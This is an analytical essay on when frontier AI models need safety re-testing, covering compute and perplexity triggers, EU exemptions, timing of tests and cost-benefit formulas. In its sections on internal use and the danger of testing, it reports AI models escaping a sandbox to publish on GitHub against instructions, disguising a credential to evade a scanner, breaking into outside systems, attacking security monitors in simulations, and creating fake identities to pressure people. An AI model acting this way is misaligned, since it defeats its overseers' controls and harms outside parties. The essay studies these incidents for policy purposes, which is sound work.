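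OpenAI's framework now covers any new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and an existing safeguards report doesn't address its risks. The second condition avoids some pointless tests. If OpenAI already protects a model as though it could help novices make biological weapons, another test for that ability would change nothing. Every covered model gets automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

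OpenAI's framework covers small updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have risen significantly and unexpectedly. This is circular again, because someone has to measure the capabilities to notice the rise, and OpenAI promises the automated tests only for models that are already covered. Running a few benchmarks that take little compute on every update would solve most of the problem.

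Under its 2026 framework, Google also uses its own judgement to decide whether a later version differs enough to need another full assessment. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published risk reports, so its 2024 numbers are not necessarily its current rule. Microsoft still requires general benchmark checks at least every six months. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine of 12 company policies included some commitment on how often to evaluate. The exceptions were Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

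Replacing numbers with judgement makes the rule harder to audit. An auditor with a company's records could establish, at least roughly, whether effective compute had doubled. Whether an update had a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold is a matter of opinion, and the people giving that opinion work for a company that wants to release the update. Judgement is better for catching changes that the rule's writers did not anticipate, but only if the company uses it honestly.

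OpenAI has since proposed a new number for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and follows directly from its loss:

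perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If further training lowers the loss to 1.9, perplexity falls to 6.7.

Perplexity is easier to calculate than effective compute but has a similar limitation. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. A company could use perplexity to trigger a test after a large pre-training run, but it would need another trigger for almost every later change to the model.

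### Exempting a model because it resembles another

A developer can also excuse a new model from some testing because it resembles one that has already passed. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that shows its model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk, although it must still make its own assessment.

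The comparison needs a safe reference model. This is normally one that has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, though a model already on the market when the code appeared can also qualify. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

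- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, including in their tools and safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk.

When a company distils a small model (the student) from its own, fully assessed larger one (the teacher), the student will usually score lower. But scores vary by chance, so a student that has kept nearly all of the teacher's skill may score higher on some benchmarks. If the two were equally good on ten benchmarks and the errors were independent, the student would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring below the teacher on all ten. Comparing their scores therefore requires an allowance for error, but a generous allowance would also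 let through a student that was slightly better at something dangerous.

The student could still fail the last condition. If the company runs the teacher behind filters on its own servers but publishes the student's weights, anyone can run the student without those filters. If the teacher is a competitor's closed model, the company probably doesn't know enough about it to use it as a reference.

Suppose the company gives an assessed model a web browser and a computer on which to run code, but changes nothing else. If the benchmarks don't use these tools, the scores will be identical and the model will meet the benchmark condition. It should still fail the other two conditions, because it may now be able to carry out an attack that it could previously only explain, and the tools are a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. To learn anything from the benchmarks, the company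 would need to repeat them with the tools connected.

The exemption is therefore sound for changes that mostly remove ability, such as distillation into a much smaller model. For changes that add something, its value depends on how well the company can foresee new dangers, and outside evaluators would be most useful for finding the ones it did not foresee. Small increases can also add up. If each exempt model were the reference for the next and each scored two points above its reference, the fifth would score ten points above the last model that outsiders had tested. Comparing every new model with the last one outsiders tested would prevent this.

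OpenAI has a looser version of the same idea. If it has found that a model doesn't reach its "High" capability threshold, versions that it fine-tunes, distils or quantises from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. (Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.) The EU code requires the company to show that the new model is similar, whereas OpenAI assumes it is unless there is reason to think otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for quantisation, which rarely makes a model better at anything, but riskier for fine-tuning, which developers do to improve a model.

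### Changes made by other people

When a developer changes its own model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all such work as part of the same model's life, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards. If the law classes the model as posing systemic risk, the developer must assess it continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The developer therefore keeps its duties when it updates the model, but no particular amount of change requires a full new evaluation.

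Different rules apply when another company alters the model. The Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the alteration used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For ordinary training, the compute formula turns this into a rule about the amount of data. If the original has N parameters and trained on D tokens, a modifier who trains all of it on M more tokens crosses the line when

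6 × N × M > (6 × N × D) ÷ 3, so M > D ÷ 3.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on more than 5.2 trillion to meet the European Commission's test. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens, a substantial collection of specialist text, would use about 1/500,000 of that threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

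The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that people who modify small models would face the same rule as people who modify large ones. If a modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For a model the size of Grok-3, the ordinary threshold is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the fallback is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 46 times lower.

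A modifier who crosses the threshold must do safety testing only if the original was already classed as a model with systemic risk. The modified version then has the same status, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the same duties as the original developer. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document its changes and training data but doesn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

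A model's abilities can improve substantially even when the modification stays below the compute threshold. Suppose another company had made DeepSeek-R1 from V3, using 14% as much compute as V3's original training. That would have been about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the threshold of 1.1 × 10²⁴, even though the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition doubled. Modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original's compute, none would become a provider, though together they would have added 90%.

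Fine-tuning can restore a hazardous ability that safeguards were hiding, or add one that the model never had. Restoring one takes very little training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that removing safeguards from open-weight models substantially increased the dangerous capabilities available to users. The evidence that a small fine-tune can add a hazardous ability is weaker. The best example in biology is the experiment with Evo 2, where fine-tuning on viruses excluded from the original training data brought only a modest gain.

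Evaluators can anticipate which abilities a later change might restore by removing the model's safeguards before release and testing it without them. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluators to fine-tune the model during testing if the company plans to publish its weights. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible for it because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk. This implies that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller changes.

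Added abilities are harder to anticipate because they depend on data that the original developer may never see. A trigger based on the content of that data would be more useful here than one based on compute. METR's template for developers behind the frontier already includes such a trigger for models specially trained on chemical or biological data. When customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the data and test the result. For an open-weight model, the rule would reach companies that publish or sell their modified versions, but not someone who fine-tunes a copy at home without telling anyone.

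### The moment of testing

A developer also has to decide when to apply a trigger. Waiting produces a more accurate result, but that result can prevent fewer harms.

| Moment | What evaluators have to work with | What a bad result can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans and forecasts | Building the model at all |
| During training | Unfinished versions | Further training |
| Before internal use | The finished model | Harm from its use inside the company |
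| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Harm by outside users |

There is nothing to test before training, so a trigger at that stage can only require preparation, such as better protection against theft. During training, evaluators can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. These tests may understate the final model's capabilities, particularly if much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning near the end. OpenAI says it will select a checkpoint for assessment if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, so this early test depends on the forecast being right.

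Most public attention goes to the last row, because release is when outsiders can see a model and a regulator can easily impose requirements. But a company may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside the company can use it. Employees give it access to code, computers and confidential data, and it may work for long periods with little supervision.

### A model in internal use

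OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong in that period. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone on difficult problems for very long stretches. Staff then saw it behave in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, its internal chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly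 closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. In another case, the model disguised an access credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor and then restored limited access.

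A rule that required testing only before public release would not have required a test before any of this happened. The closed contest entry also shows that harm from internal use can be hard to undo. The entry was harmless, but a model that published something dangerous in the same way could not have taken it back.

OpenAI's deployment tests missed the behaviour because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods, so running the same tests earlier would not have been enough. Developers should therefore evaluate a model again when it becomes able to work for much longer, just as they should when it gets new tools, and the new evaluation has to include longer tasks.

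The episode is limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. Most of it concerns how the model behaved, not the most it could do if someone asked it to cause harm, although finding a way out of a sandbox also takes security skill. The company itself reported the episode, selected the examples and gave no figures for how often the failures occurred. The basic facts are probably reliable, because companies have little reason to invent such failures.

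OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, so it may have covered this model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, praises the attention to models acting against their developers' wishes during internal use but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. In the framework's main table of thresholds, only a "High" rating for cyber capabilities calls for such safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, so a company that waits for that rating must first test the model's cyber skills.

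Even a test before internal use can come too late, because evaluators have to run the model to test it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain very capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitoring that now applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI decides whether to apply it by comparing a new model with an earlier one, so monitoring can begin before anyone has tested the new model for a specific danger.

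OpenAI has since moved its formal checks earlier too. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outside evaluators will also get access to some unreleased models, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

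OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to combine the safeguards for training and deployment. In the revision, OpenAI will have to decide how thorough each review of an updated model should be. A company that updated one model every month and reviewed each update before internal use and again before release would carry out 24 reviews a year. Most would have to be quick, automated checks against the last full evaluation.

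## Precautionary testing

In precautionary testing, evaluators fully test a model without specific evidence that it is dangerous, because nobody has ruled danger out. Compute thresholds, benchmark triggers and re-testing rules, by contrast, require a full evaluation only when some fact about the model gives a reason for one.

People also use the word "precaution" for a decision made after testing. A developer may find the test results ambiguous and apply the safeguards for a dangerous model anyway, which is precautionary classification. This needs a separate justification from precautionary testing, because a test takes money and staff time once and produces information, while the burden of a classification lasts as long as the safeguards do and the classification itself adds no information about the model.

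### When a test is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability and s the chance that the test finds it if it is there. L is the harm that people avoid by finding it, and C is the full cost of testing. The test finds a dangerous capability with probability p × s, so its expected benefit is p × s × L, and it is worth running when

p × s × L > C, or p > C ÷ (s × L).

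If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, finding one avoids $1 billion of harm and testing costs $2 million, the break-even probability is

2,000,000 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.2%. A suspicion of one in 450 is enough.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. L is usually much less than the damage from a catastrophe, because most dangerous models may never cause one and safeguards stop only some attempts. C includes any delay to the release as well as the evaluators' fees.

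| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| The test catches only 10% of dangerous models | 2% |
| Finding the danger avoids $70 million of harm (a 7% chance of a $1 billion catastrophe) | 3.2% |
| The test delays a release, at a further cost of $20 million | 2.4% |
| A $10,000 check replaces the test and catches 5% of dangerous models | 0.02% |

Justifying a ban requires much stronger suspicion. Suppose keeping the model off the market would cost its users and developer $500 million in lost benefits. A ban avoids the harm whether or not a test would have found the danger, so it is worthwhile when p × L exceeds $500 million, or when p is above 50%. At a suspicion of 1%, the test has an expected benefit of $9 million and costs $2 million, while the ban has an expected benefit of $10 million and costs $500 million. Very weak suspicion can therefore justify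 a test when it falls far short of justifying a ban. American courts similarly accept weaker evidence for testing a chemical than for restricting it.

Both p and L are mostly guesses. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own staff debate how large the biological risk is, and even whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. If p could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, and L anything from $100 million to $100 billion, the expected benefit of the test lies somewhere between $9,000 and $900 million. Supporters and opponents of the test can therefore each choose figures that favor their position. A large enough L also justifies testing almost any model. If L is $1 trillion, the break-even probability is about two in a million, low enough to require testing many models that no sensible evaluator would test.

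The rule is more reliable for ranking models than for deciding about a single model. If evaluators use the same L for every model, an error in L doesn't change the ranking. They then need to judge only which models are more likely to be dangerous, which is easier than estimating each model's probability of being dangerous.

### Classifying a model as dangerous without proof

Safeguards cost more than tests but less than bans. If a set of safeguards costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, it is worth applying when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. A company that has tested a model and still thinks there is a 5% chance it is dangerous should therefore apply them, even though the model is probably harmless.

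Anthropic describes its original safety policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a specified capability level must get specified protections. Precautionary classification is for cases where evaluators can't tell whether a model has exceeded that level.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block detailed help with biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. It had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model, as it acknowledges in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

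The evidence on whether Opus 4 added significant risk was mixed. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, which went up to 2.8. Anthropic considered a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way. Taken at face value, those margins allow a ratio as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, and as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but because the range extends past 5, a significant additional risk is hard to rule out.

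Other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, just above the 80% that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model has reached the threshold. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far below the 27 that would have caused concern. All participants in the planning trial also made critical errors.

Anthropic had partly decided what to do before it saw these results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary, so that it would be ready and could learn from running them. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, at the same time as that model but under the ordinary safeguards.

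A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether the distinction let the company avoid technically breaking an earlier promise. One practical difference is that treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 is provisional. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

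The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which began the month after Opus 4's release, found no clear benefit from AI. In the chat records, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, which is consistent with the critical errors in Anthropic's trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. AI therefore helped less with hands-on work. But the laboratory trial mixed models from three companies, so it can't show that Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 was unnecessary.

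OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It rated the system "High" in biology, a rating for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it stated in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models were already close to High and that a series of small improvements could push a model past the threshold.

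The test results were consistent with a small step in capability. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. On open questions about laboratory protocols, it did better than the others but stayed below the median expert. It answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly speed up research for people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

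An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the rating as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it gave the main reasoning model the same rating, still without definitive evidence.

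OpenAI settled the question much faster for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, with a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

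Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

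Further tests by the developer confirmed the suspicion for only one of the three, Astra. Cyber evaluators can try a model against real software in an isolated laboratory, but biological evaluators can't ask anyone to make the weapon. A provisional classification may therefore last much longer in biology, and its drawbacks matter more. Anthropic expects its filters to block some legitimate requests, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt harmless work, including cyber defense.

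### Testing every model by default

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for government rules that apply before anyone has shown a model to be dangerous. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly. A duty to test every new model would follow from the first reason. Under that duty, nobody would have to predict which models were dangerous or argue about which ones the rules covered. Evaluators would also learn how many dangerous models the usual indicators miss.

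The average cost of testing every model looks acceptable, but testing the least suspicious ones can cost more than the harm it avoids. If 200 models appear in a year and 10 are dangerous, testing them all at $2 million each costs $400 million and finds nine, at about $44 million per dangerous model found. Suppose 150 of the 200 each have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Testing those 150 costs $300 million and avoids an expected $135 million of harm, so it would be better to skip most of them and test only a random sample.

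Small developers would also struggle to afford such a duty. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, a $2 million test would cost about 3% as much as the computing for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, 29% as much as for a 10²⁵ run and almost 30 times as much as for a 10²³ run. A university group that publishes a small model for free has no revenue to pay for the test. Yet testing before release can matter most for open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn against both overregulation that stifles innovation and moving too slowly.

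Money wouldn't solve the shortage of evaluators. At AISI's pace of about 15 systems a year, testing 200 models would take 13 years. When staff are the limit, C has to include the value of the test they could have run instead. If evaluators spend a slot on a model with a 0.3% chance of being dangerous and skip one with a 5% chance, they lose about $42 million of expected benefit. Automation would only partly ease the shortage. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise behind a new chemical or biological weapon, and found that most of the case rested on work with human testers.

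Developers required to test everything might run tests too shallow to be informative. Ho and Berg, in an article for Epoch AI, question whether even the leading companies' biological evaluations measure the risk that amateurs will develop weapons. Conclusions about Opus 4, for example, depend heavily on the choice of test. If Anthropic had used only its 33 knowledge questions, the model would have looked slightly less worrying than its predecessor. The Virology Capabilities Test alone would have been uninformative, because the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded the expert average on it.

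A shallow test can be worthwhile if it is cheap and people treat only a bad result as informative. The $10,000 check in the table misses 95% of dangerous models, but it is worth its cost even when suspicion is very low. It does harm if a developer drops a safeguard because of a clean result.

Exempting small developers from testing, as some laws partly do, reduces their burden but also leaves out any dangerous models they build. It would often be better for a public body to choose the small developers' models that are most likely to be dangerous, test them at its own expense, and publish enough of the results for others to use. One thorough evaluation of a popular open-weight model would help every company that builds on it, although a substantially fine-tuned version would still need its own test.

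Some testing is already shared. The Frontier Model Forum distributes the Virology Capabilities Test to the major companies, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Forum in 2025. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, but the US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with it on testing its models since February 2024. To protect secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only general results and guidance. Small developers would need similar access, and a government that funded the work would need more evaluators than any government now employs.

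### The danger of testing

AI models reached real outside systems in several incidents that came to light in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and that the company didn't know about the break-in until a week later. Herald Business reports that Anthropic reviewed its model's past behaviour and found unauthorised intrusions into three companies' systems. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept a large reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet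 its new security requirements, although Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

This risk belongs in C. If q is the chance that a test causes an outside incident and H is the average harm of one, then

C = direct cost of testing + q × H.

A 1% chance of a $50 million incident raises C from $2 million to $2.5 million and the break-even probability from 0.22% to 0.28%. A 5% chance of a $200 million incident raises them to $12 million and 1.3%. These figures are invented. A few incidents are too little evidence to estimate q, especially since nobody has published how many tests ended without one.

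The risk of a model escaping a test is greatest for the models that most need testing, since a weak model is unlikely to break out. Skipping the test wouldn't remove the danger, because a model that can escape a test may also cause trouble in ordinary use. Better containment is therefore usually more sensible than less testing. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators often remove such safeguards to see what a model can do, so they need other protections instead.

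Developers can also check a model's behaviour before a riskier test. OpenAI built a simulation in which a model could either work on a very hard task or attack the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the security systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is somewhat reassuring about Astra, but a model that recognises the simulation might behave differently elsewhere.

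### The incentive not to look

If a dangerous result brings expensive duties, a developer can save money by not testing. Let K be the loss that the developer itself avoids by finding the danger, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and D the cost of the duties that follow. Testing voluntarily pays the developer when

p × s × (K − D) > C.

If K is $30 million and D is $50 million, the left side is negative and testing never pays, however likely the danger is. Even if K is $130 million, the developer gains from testing only when p is above 2.8%. The threshold for society as a whole is lower, at 0.2%, because most of the $1 billion of harm would fall on people other than the developer.

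Companies also have motives to test, including concern for the public and for their own reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI did test the models they later classified as dangerous or possibly dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers avoid testing, because skipped tests produce no results to publish.

A default duty to test still lets the developer decide how thoroughly to test. A developer could satisfy a vague duty with a test that catches only 5% of dangerous models. To prevent this, the law would have to set minimum standards for elicitation and computing budgets, or have someone other than the developer run the test.

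Regulators could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the safeguards apply unless it shows that the model doesn't need them. Anthropic's policy in 2025 worked this way. It required the stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under such a rule, ignorance no longer saves money. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test clears 80% of harmless models. A $2 million test then has an expected saving of at least

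0.95 × 0.8 × $50 million = $38 million.

The developer now has a strong reason to test, but it also has a strong reason to want its model to pass. A test that misses most dangerous models clears more models and so saves the developer more money. The standard of proof therefore matters a great deal, and good proof is getting harder to produce. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

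When the safeguards cost less than the test, the developer will adopt them and never find out what the model can do. That is reasonable if the safeguards are sufficient, but a more capable model might need stronger ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore required a further assessment, alongside the upgrade to ASL-3, to confirm that the model didn't need safeguards beyond that level.

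A burden of proof works best for closed models, whose developers can add filters and later remove them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so a developer that can't prove its model harmless may have to keep the weights private. The rule then amounts to a ban on publishing the weights, which needs much stronger grounds than a 0.2% suspicion. A publicly funded test would give small open-weight developers a way to meet the burden.
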